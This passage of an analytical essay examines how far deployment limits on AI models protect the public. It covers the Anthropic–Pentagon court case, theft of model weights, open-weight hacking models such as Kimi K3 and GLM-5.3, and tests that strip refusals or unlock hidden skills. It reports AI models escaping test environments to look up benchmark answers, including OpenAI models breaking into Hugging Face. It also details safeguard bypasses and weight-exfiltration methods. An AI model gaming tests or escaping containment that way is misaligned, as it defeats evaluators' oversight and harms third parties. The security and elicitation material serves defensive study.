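The appeals court was interpreting a broader law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that they did not matter. Anthropic argued that it had no kill switch, and in the California case nobody disputed that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot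 use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deception and did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes.

In its petition for rehearing, Anthropic argues that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). So as of December 2026, the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude stands under the 2018 law, while the California ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies. No court has ordered Anthropic to permit either of the two uses.

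### Would a limit in training have helped?

The D.C. Circuit judges worried that Anthropic could add restrictions to the next version of Claude. A company that can add restrictions in training can also remove them, so a limit set in training does not bind the developer that made it. Whoever owns the weights and the training pipeline can teach the model what the first round of training left out.

Such a limit does make giving in slower. Anthropic could have dropped the two bans with a signature on the afternoon of the deadline, but it could not have trained a missing skill into the model in the three days between the meeting and the deadline. But the Pentagon had been pressing its demand since the autumn and allowed six months for the phase-out, so it could probably have waited for a training run.

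The extra work would also have involved more people, because an executive can sign a contract almost alone, while retraining a model takes engineers, some of whom may object. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. case, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, so objections were a real possibility. On a classified project, though, only the staff doing the work might see it.

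Neither the ban on mass surveillance of Americans nor the ban on autonomous warfare corresponds to a skill that a developer could leave out of a model. Mass surveillance of Americans uses the same abilities as the foreign intelligence analysis that Anthropic's policy allowed, which are reading records, linking them and summarising the result. The surveillance is objectionable because of whose records they are, and no choice of training data can make a model able to analyse foreigners' records but unable to analyse Americans'. A developer could do slightly more about autonomous warfare by not training a model to work for long periods without supervision, but that would also make the model worse at the long software tasks that many customers pay for.

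Amodei argued that Claude could not yet fight reliably without human control. In effect, the model already lacked the skill, and the Pentagon still wanted the restriction lifted. Leaving a skill out of a model does not stop a customer from using the model for that job anyway, and an unreliable autonomous weapon may be more dangerous to bystanders than a reliable one.

The Pentagon also had alternatives. OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to the terms, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from. In the first section's cost comparison, *A* is the cost of getting the capability from another model. It was probably not negligible, since Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the same meeting and his officials kept negotiating after the designation. Still, a training-side limit at Anthropic alone would have affected only what the Pentagon could do with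 Claude.

Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the law, moving the limits into training might have made Anthropic's legal position worse, because a customer can read a contract clause more easily than it can inspect what training has done to a model. The government told Judge Lin that it feared Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously" alter Claude to suit its moral and policy views. She found no evidence that the company had done so or planned to. But the fear is not absurd in general, since Fable 5 launched with a hidden limit. A developer that trains limits into a government's model would do well to tell the government exactly what it left out.

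## Stolen weights

The Pentagon held its copies of Claude under a contract, and Anthropic could at least argue in court about what the contract allowed. A thief signs no contract and has no account the developer could close. The public's main protection from a thief is the difficulty of getting the weights, labeled *W* in the first section's cost comparison.

### What goes with the copy

A stolen copy contains the model's skills and its refusal training, though a little fine-tuning can remove the refusals. Classifiers, monitoring, account bans and tool restrictions stay with the developer.

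The thief needs more than the weights to use the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, also lists the computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, which is the layout of the network that the developer fixes before training. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

A serious attacker would have little trouble running a stolen model. A small cluster of chips is enough to run a frontier model, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. In 2024 RAND estimated that a leading model cost less than half a cent to run for about 750 words of output. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and someone who steals a model avoids nearly all of its training cost.

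RAND's list leaves out the scaffold, which matters more now than it did in 2024. A thief who wants a chatbot needs very little scaffolding, but one who wants the model to carry out long hacking operations has to build or borrow a good scaffold. The stolen copy also stops improving, so a thief who wants a newer version has to break in again.

### Attack vectors and security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and compiled a list of 38 ways an attacker could get closer to a model's weights. They range from exploiting unpatched software and stealing passwords to bribery, blackmail, getting an accomplice hired, tampering with a supplier's product and taking over the building by military force. Attackers have used the vast majority of these methods against real targets. Each can be an independent route to the weights, so strong defences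 against hacking do not make up for weak ones against bribery.

The experts also rated how feasible each vector is for five classes of attacker. Eight of the 38 are probably out of reach for criminals and disgruntled employees but within reach of states. RAND used these ratings to derive five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
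|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attempts | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or opportunistic efforts | Weights kept on servers only, with every copy tracked |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through software that resists copying, a programme to detect insider threats |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four independent layers of security |
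| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production, eight independent layers |

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. It thought developers would need new hardware and probably help from the national security community to reach it. The experts agreed closely on the two lowest levels and much less on the top two. Some thought that SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a determined major power. They disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most.

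A single figure for *W* is misleading when the attacker is a state. RAND points out that states build hacking tools and reuse them, so one more operation costs them much less than developing the capability. RAND's analysis also assumes a foreign state acting in secret. A company's own government has easier ways to get a model, as the Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests.

Outside estimates of the leading developers' progress on security are rough. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an undated assessment (probably from 2024), rated most of them SL2 or SL3 and estimated that SL5 could take five years of research and development. Its argument about incentives has probably held up better than its ratings. SL5 is expensive and slows a company's own work, while much of the benefit goes to the public, so a company in a race has reason to stop short of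 it. Security teams can't publish the details of their defences without helping attackers, so outsiders have little to check a company's assurances against.

### What companies and laws require

Weight security is common to the safety policies of twelve companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The policies call for stronger security as a model becomes more dangerous. Google DeepMind's framework has recommended measures from roughly SL2 to roughly SL4, with the highest for models that could do AI research almost without people. In 2025, Anthropic's policy aimed to protect weights against most attackers, but not against a state programme that targeted the company specifically. The policies are voluntary, and companies can revise them.

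Some of the most capable models are never released to the public, but thieves could still steal their weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that when a model used only inside a company poses more risk than the company's best public model, the company should have to defend it against at least the state-backed groups in RAND's fourth class of attackers.

Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories are expected to specify which attackers their security is meant to stop. The code exempts a model if a more capable one is already available for anyone to download, which follows the same reasoning as the cost comparison in the first section. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish their approach to securing unreleased weights but sets no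 minimum level of security. It requires them to report a theft of weights to the state only if the theft leads to death or injury.

Anthropic proposed stricter federal rules in June 2026. They include security requirements for weights and a duty to report serious security incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Congress has not adopted them.

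### The record so far

In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of LLaMA, its new language model, to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week somebody had posted the file for anyone to download. RAND cites this leak and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024 as its basis for saying that one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly in at least one case, and arguably two. Both files got out through people who had received them legitimately, which shows how weak a promise not to share is once many people hold a copy. Meta itself published the weights of LLaMA's successor in July 2023, which made the first leak less important in practice.

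Two incidents at leading developers became public in October 2026. In the first, the security startup Cathedral used AI agents to get into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents came in through other companies' software for sales, personnel and IT. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic says the agents never reached weights, source code or customers' conversations, and that it shut off their access on the day its monitoring flagged them. It also accuses Cathedral of overstating the danger and not disclosing all of its testing. Cathedral says it minimized its access to data.

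If Anthropic's account is right, the separation between its office systems and its weights held. But the salaries and private messages exposed in the intrusion could help an attacker decide whom to bribe, deceive or threaten, all tactics on RAND's list. A real attacker might also have stayed quiet and waited.

In the second incident, OpenAI found a recording device behind a television in a conference room on 30 September. On 9 October the FBI arrested one of the company's engineers, whom prosecutors accuse of hiding it. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that he had pleaded not guilty. The charge concerns only the interception of conversations, and the complaint doesn't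 explain why he might have wanted the recordings.

A microphone could pick up a description of a model's architecture, but not a trillion weights. RAND considers architecture harder to protect than weights because an engineer can memorize it. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk, and security level 3 (SL3) is the first level designed to stop them.

As of December 2026, no developer of a closed frontier model appears to have publicly confirmed that anyone broke in and stole its weights. This is limited evidence that no such theft has happened. RAND notes that most advanced, long-running intrusions go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. A state that had stolen a model would benefit from using it secretly. The developer might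 not know about the theft, and if it did, it might have commercial reasons not to announce it.

### Limiting the outgoing data

Weights are much larger than passwords or customer lists, which gives the defender an advantage. A developer can cap the amount of data that may leave the servers holding the model. If *S* is the size of the model and *r* is the rate at which a thief can send data out, copying takes

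$$T = \frac{S}{r}.$$

A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 2 terabytes. How much a long copying time helps the defender depends on how likely the defender is to notice the theft. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes a fixed chance *p* of detection each day, so the thief finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*, where *T* is the copying time in days. The next table applies both formulas to the trillion-weight model, using invented rates.

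| Rate the thief can use | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Chance of finishing unnoticed if *p* is 0.1% | Chance if *p* is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second, with no cap | 27 minutes | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 100 gigabytes a day | 20 days | 98% | 82% |
| 10 gigabytes a day | 200 days | 82% | 13% |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 2,000 days, or 5.5 years | 14% | Practically zero |

Cutting the rate to a tenth helps about as much as making detection ten times as likely, because for small *p* the thief's chance is close to *e* raised to the power −*pS*/*r*. A cap therefore does little for a developer that isn't monitoring for theft. With good monitoring, it can stretch a half-hour theft over months, with a chance of discovery each day. In practice the chance of detection probably isn't constant, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their formula ignores that more activity by the attacker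 might make discovery more likely.

A cap on the total data a popular model sends out would hardly delay a thief who could use all of it, because the model has to send so much to serve its users. According to the study's estimates, a text service with 100 million daily users sends about 3 terabytes a day, more than the size of the whole trillion-weight model. Developers also have to inspect the traffic, so that a thief can send only data that passes for normal answers. Under the study's assumptions about how much data a thief could hide this way, copying 2 terabytes from a text service would take about nine years.

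If the service also sent each user half an hour of video a day, it would need to send out about 38,000 times as much data as for text, and the same calculation gives about two hours to steal the weights. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from those that assemble the final images, sound and video, so that only the assembly servers need fast outside connections.

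The researchers also estimate that a thief who first compresses the weights could shorten the transfer from months to days, so a cap that looks tight for the full-size file may be far too loose. This is an extrapolation for frontier models, because the researchers measured how well models work after compression on only two small models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. When compressed to its smallest size, the larger one lost 22 percentage points on a test of general knowledge.

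The study tested three defences on small models. The first, further training to make the weights harder to compress, raised the cost of compression by only 3 to 10%. The second changes the weights at regular intervals without changing the model's behaviour. This is meant to stop a thief from fitting together pieces taken at different times, but an attacker can largely reverse the changes. The most promising was a forensic watermark, a hidden mark that records when and where a particular copy was in use. It takes a tenth of a second to add and survived ordinary fine-tuning, though the researchers did not test it against someone trying to remove it. A watermark can show a developer which site leaked and may help in court, but it does not prevent theft.

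RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful and do little to hinder legitimate use, while others thought they would be ineffective and harm customers. Both groups could be right about different products, since a text model for a few thousand vetted users needs very little bandwidth and a public video service needs an enormous amount.

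### Why nobody can call a copy back

A developer that discovers a theft can fix the security flaw and change its passwords, but the stolen copy still works. If the thief has shared it with a small group, Barnett thinks the authorities might be able to stop it from spreading further, but it would be extremely hard to verify that nobody had made another copy. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a disk that anyone can buy. Running them doesn't require the huge data centres that a government could find and monitor.

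Barnett argues that a company may be unable to prove to others that it has deleted a model it considers too dangerous to keep, and calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. Training a large model produces many copies, because developers run it on many machines at once and save versions along the way. Even with tamper-proof logs, someone might recover the weights by measuring physical signals that the hardware gives off, and the company itself would find this much easier than an outsider would.

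He concludes that creating a catastrophically dangerous model should at least trigger monitoring of what the developer runs on its machines, and continued surveillance to check that nobody is removing the weights. He gives no end date. Since nobody can show that the last copy is gone, these measures would have to continue indefinitely, or until the model is no longer dangerous compared with what everyone else has. They might still come too late, because somebody could have taken a copy before the surveillance began. The EU code, by contrast, lets a developer's security duties for a model end once it has securely deleted the weights, which assumes that someone can tell whether any copies remain.

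Barnett is concerned with rival states that need proof from each other, which is a demanding standard. A company that deletes a model reduces the risk of theft even if it can't convince a foreign government that it did so, and most models become less worth stealing as others catch up. His argument is strongest for models he defines as catastrophically dangerous, including those that could help build a more dangerous successor. He considers it far easier not to train such models.

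Leaving a dangerous skill out of an otherwise useful model gives some protection if the weights are stolen, but how much depends on who gets them. By RAND's ratings, the attackers most likely to defeat good security are states, and they can also best afford the chips and specialists to teach the model the missing skill. Leaving the skill out would delay them somewhat. It protects more against a public leak like LLaMA's, which made the weights available to many people with no means of retraining a large model. If a thief posted a stolen model online, most people who downloaded it would likewise be limited to the skills already in the weights.

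## Published weights: Kimi K3

Some developers publish their models' weights, so people can get them without stealing them. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and put the weights online on 27 July, according to Forkast. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and the download is about 1.5 terabytes. Its licence requires companies that sell access to the model and earn more than $20 million a year to negotiate terms with Moonshot, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Moonshot cannot see what people do with their copies.

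In the first section's notation, publishing the weights makes *W* zero. The cost of restoring, *R*, is also close to zero if the model helps with dangerous work as released. Four days before the weights appeared, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published evidence that it does.

### The tests of 23 July

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two hacking tests that the institutes gave K3. One of them, ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 flaws from after 2023 in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model starts with a known flaw and tries to build an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of it. It earns partial credit for steps such as reaching the faulty code or making the program crash. The last and most serious stage is arbitrary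 code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. A model can therefore score fairly well without producing an attack that a criminal would want.

"The Last Ones" is a simulated company network with about 20 machines, and a complete attack on it takes 32 steps. The institutes estimate that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to plan and carry out the rest of the attack alone. K3 had ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

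| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model at hacking until K3 overtook it. K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models had completed it in six and seven out of ten.

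One success in ten attempts is weak evidence about K3's true success rate, which could be below 1% or above 40%. If the rate were 10% and the attempts independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Attempts are also cheap. AISI estimated that a full-length run on this network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. A failed attempt on a real company might alert somebody, but the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Its designers had also deliberately included an attack route. The institutes concluded only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself when somebody directs it to and gives it access to the network.

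The institutes switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure the most those models could do. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, so the testers did not need to bypass them. The table therefore compares what K3 does for anyone with what the US models do for very few people. An ordinary Fable 5 user's request for an exploit went to Opus 4.8, which scored 40% on ExploitBench, not accounting for its own filters. The two scores come from different testers, but they suggest that K3 was already nearly as useful as the best American product to someone without special access.

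The assessment was also quick, and because of the way Moonshot hosted K3, the institutes could run only some of their usual tests. They estimated K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone.

K3 was weaker at hacking than its results in other fields would suggest, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers an explanation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to train K3. Fable's classifiers block requests for exploits, so its answers would contain very few. If that is right, a deployment limit at one company kept a skill out of another company's weights. But the accusation is unproven, and the public had been able to use Fable for only about 18 days when K3 came out. Moonshot may instead have trained K3 less on hacking than its American rivals trained their models.

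### Stronger open models within weeks

Irregular, a security research firm, later ran its own copy of K3. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model the firm had seen solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, its set of multi-stage attacks. At the end of 2025, every model with published results had scored zero on that benchmark. K3 solved nothing in a harder suite that involves finding new flaws in real software. Irregular thinks K3 has enough security knowledge and falls short of the best closed models mainly in staying on track through long operations.

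K3 was the open-weight model best at hacking for about a month. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had deliberately rewarded in training for finding security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company considered the model dangerous enough to withhold its weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, and then published them.

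Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could in April. They also report that, in simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on the Claude models with their safeguards on. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

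Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to a restricted model, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But testers without that interest also found a large jump. Irregular saw GLM-5.3 complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from any openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute judged the model more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

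The research group Epoch AI ran a test closer to a real attack. A fix for a flaw in the Firefox browser can become public before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

### How long the lag is

AISI measures how far open models trail closed ones by matching an open model with the closed model that performs about equally well and counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

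The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, a closed model from four months earlier. CAISI (2026) also matched these two models in its own assessment. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to elicit their capabilities.

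In October, Epoch AI put open models' lag behind closed ones at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. That doesn't show that the lag is growing again, since Epoch AI used different tests and the closed models had improved sharply in between. AISI had warned that its July figure could not be used to predict whether open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3 seems to have matched Mythos Preview at building complete exploits in a little under five months, counting from Anthropic's announcement to when Z.ai published the weights.

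### What the lag does to the argument

The case against relying on deployment limits assumes that a leak gives attackers something they would otherwise lack. After a few months, that may stop being true. Suppose an open model with the same skill appears *L* months after a closed one, and the closed weights leak *t* months after their release. The leak brings the skill to attackers

$$E = \max(0,\; L - t)$$

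months earlier than they would have had it anyway. The table uses both ends of AISI's range.

| Closed weights leak after | Skill arrives early by, if *L* is 4 months | If *L* is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| 3 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| 6 months | 0 | 1 month |
| 9 months | 0 | 0 |

If the closed developer had left the skill out of its weights, it would have delayed the skill's spread by months at most, because the limit would have applied to only one company. A leak late in a model's life does almost no additional harm.

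The months of lag still matter. Before GLM-5.3 arrived, Anthropic's vetted partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, though repairs did not keep up. Each new model also restarts the lag, so a state that could steal every closed model on its release would always be *L* months ahead of what the public can download.

In June, Uren (2026) wrote in the security newsletter *Seriously Risky Business* that he thought progress in open models had already made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. This was premature, since the best open model that month performed like a closed one from February, and in July K3 still failed to achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks. By September he was largely right about Mythos Preview, but not about its successors, which had advanced further by then.

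The lag is short because a few companies, most of them Chinese, choose to train strong models and publish their weights. If those companies kept a skill out of their models' weights, *A*, the cost of getting it elsewhere, would stay high for longer, and a closed developer's restraint would matter more. AISI's figures cover only hacking, and AISI warns against applying them to other abilities.

### Moonshot's attempt to cut the skill

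On 23 October Moonshot announced its next release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training so that the model would not push the limits of what freely available models can do. Moonshot promised the weights by 4 November, and they are now public.

The company also reported the cut's effect on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, and a version trained without the cut solved 90.5%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. K3 had solved 33.3%, so the cut prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

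Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* suggests where the rest came from. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields, and it became much better at long programming tasks. Exploiting software mostly requires understanding programs and persisting with them, so a model that learns to program well probably learns most of it anyway. The K3 weights that anyone could download in July were also the starting point for a model much better at hacking, although few people could afford the training that produced it.

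Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash already solved 85.7% of the same tasks. Attackers can use that model instead, so the cut lowered the success rate available to them by at most 4.8 percentage points, about half of K3.1 Pro's own drop. All of these numbers come from Moonshot, which has some reason to choose a test that shows the cut if it wants credit for caution.

### Whether to publish

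The main argument against publishing weights is that it cannot be undone. A developer that holds a model back can still publish it later. According to AISI, a developer that publishes gives up the ability to detect misuse, improve safeguards as people find holes in them, control who has access, and withdraw the model. In June Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everybody within a day. In August K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, and by then Moonshot could not take back the copies.

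Publishing a model's weights leaves only limited safeguards. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai protected GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is included when someone downloads the model. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

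AISI also describes the benefits of open models. An organisation can run one without sending its data to anyone, adapt it, and pay only for the computing. Researchers can study its internal workings, including for safety, and no provider can change or discontinue it. Open models can also be cheaper to run, for attackers as well as legitimate users. A full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far.

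Open models also help defenders. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find the answers to their test (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the intrusion with commercial models. The providers' guardrails blocked their requests, which contained large amounts of real attack code, because the filters could not tell an analyst from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on their own machines, which also kept the stolen passwords and the attacker's data in-house, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

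Closed developers can answer that they offer defenders unfiltered access too. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. But such access helps only defenders who enrol before they need it. Z.ai argues more broadly that small security teams and open-source developers should not depend on a few closed companies for their tools. However, defenders have to get a fix to every user, while an attacker needs only one user who hasn't installed it, and Epoch AI's Firefox result suggests that attackers can now exploit this delay cheaply.

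Few actual harms are on record. According to Blanco, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of known attacks is fair evidence against the most alarming predictions but poor evidence about smaller attacks, because victims seldom learn which model an attacker used. Hugging Face left open in its disclosure whether a hosted model or an open-weight one had broken in. The public found out because OpenAI checked its systems and came forward, but a developer cannot make that check when its model runs on an attacker's own hardware.

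## Testing a model with its limits removed: gpt-oss and others

A developer that relies on deployment limits has to make a safety case, which is a structured argument that the limits are enough. The safety case has to estimate how likely the limits are to fail and how much harm would follow. To estimate the harm, the developer must know what the weights can do without those limits. Tests of the finished product can't show this, because a model that refuses a dangerous task and a model that can't do it both score zero.

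OpenAI published the weights of its model gpt-oss in August 2025. The released version scored zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing and gave it more practice in biology, it scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20% (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

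Testers look for latent capability by doing roughly what an attacker would do.

| What the testers do | What they hope to find |
|---|---|
| Make a version that does not refuse, often called "helpful-only", and switch off the classifiers | Skill that safeguards hold back |
| Supply better tools, a better scaffold and more attempts | Skill that a poor setup fails to bring out |
| Fine-tune the model for the dangerous task | The most that an attacker with money could get from the weights |

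Fine-tuning for a dangerous task takes the most resources, and it can be unclear whether the testers have brought out a skill the model already had or taught it a new one. A safety case has to cover both, since an attacker could do either.

### How much refusals hide

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured how models change when only their refusals are removed. They used ten open-weight models with between half a billion and 405 billion weights, from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. They removed the refusals with published methods, one of which needs only a few dozen training examples.

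They measured knowledge and willingness separately. For knowledge they used nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but cover subjects close to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. For willingness they sent each model openly dangerous requests and counted how often it complied. Their estimate of a model's effective dangerous capability is the product of the two:

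$$\text{effective capability} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}$$

Removing the refusals barely changed accuracy. Compliance with dangerous biology requests rose from under 5% for most of the Llama models to as much as 95%. The next table applies the formula to the smallest and largest Llama models, using round figures of 5% compliance before removal and 95% after for both.

| Llama model | Accuracy on biology questions | Effective capability with refusals | Effective capability without |
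|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 55% | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| 405 billion weights | 85% | 0.04 | 0.81 |

In this calculation, the gap grows from 0.50 to 0.77 only because the larger model knows more. The gap that Dombrowski and colleagues measured also grew with model size in both families. The models' effective capability with refusals in place stayed roughly constant across sizes, so anyone who tested only the released versions would have missed the growing risk.

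The measure is rough. Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from building a weapon, and a model may do worse on dangerous questions than on harmless ones in the same field. Random guessing would score 25%, so the formula overrates small models, and the true gap may widen faster than the formula suggests. None of the models had safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning the models to remove refusals also lowered their scores on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models, although another method caused almost no loss. The researchers could not run their own toolkit on the largest model with only eight chips, so they fine-tuned a compressed copy. Kimi K3 has about seven times as many weights, which would be some obstacle to an amateur but not to a company or a state.

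### Skills that ordinary prompts miss

Testers can easily notice a refusal, but if a model has a skill that no ordinary prompt brings out, they cannot know whether they have found everything it can do. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, solved this problem by hiding skills deliberately. They trained models of about 7 billion weights to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the skill without the password and compared the result with the model's performance when given the password.

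In tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good worked example often brought back most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Examples from one subject often restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

Without good examples, the results were mixed. Answers from a weaker model brought back only part of the skill, however many the researchers used. When they had no examples and could only mark the model's own answers right or wrong, reinforcement learning often worked. It did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model gave so few correct answers that there was little to reward. This is a serious problem for testing advanced models, because if a model's hidden skill exceeds that of the best human experts,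 nobody can write the examples that would reveal it. A poor test result is then weak evidence that the skill is missing.

These were small models by today's standards, and the researchers had hidden the skills by fine-tuning, which may hide them only shallowly. To check this, they trained tiny models from scratch with the lock in place. Unlocking those took two to four times as much data, which was still not much. A skill that a model conceals for some other reason might be harder to recover.

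The experiment suggests a practical way to tell a suppressed skill from an absent one. One worked example cannot teach a model to program, so if a model can program after seeing one, the ability was already in its weights.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, its researchers went beyond removing refusals and tried to make the larger version, with about 120 billion weights, as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but had skilled staff, relevant data, good training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They used OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods, which few real attackers could match.

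The researchers tested whether the model could reach the level that OpenAI calls "High". In biology, a model at this level gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers compared their modified model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. In biology, they also compared it with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

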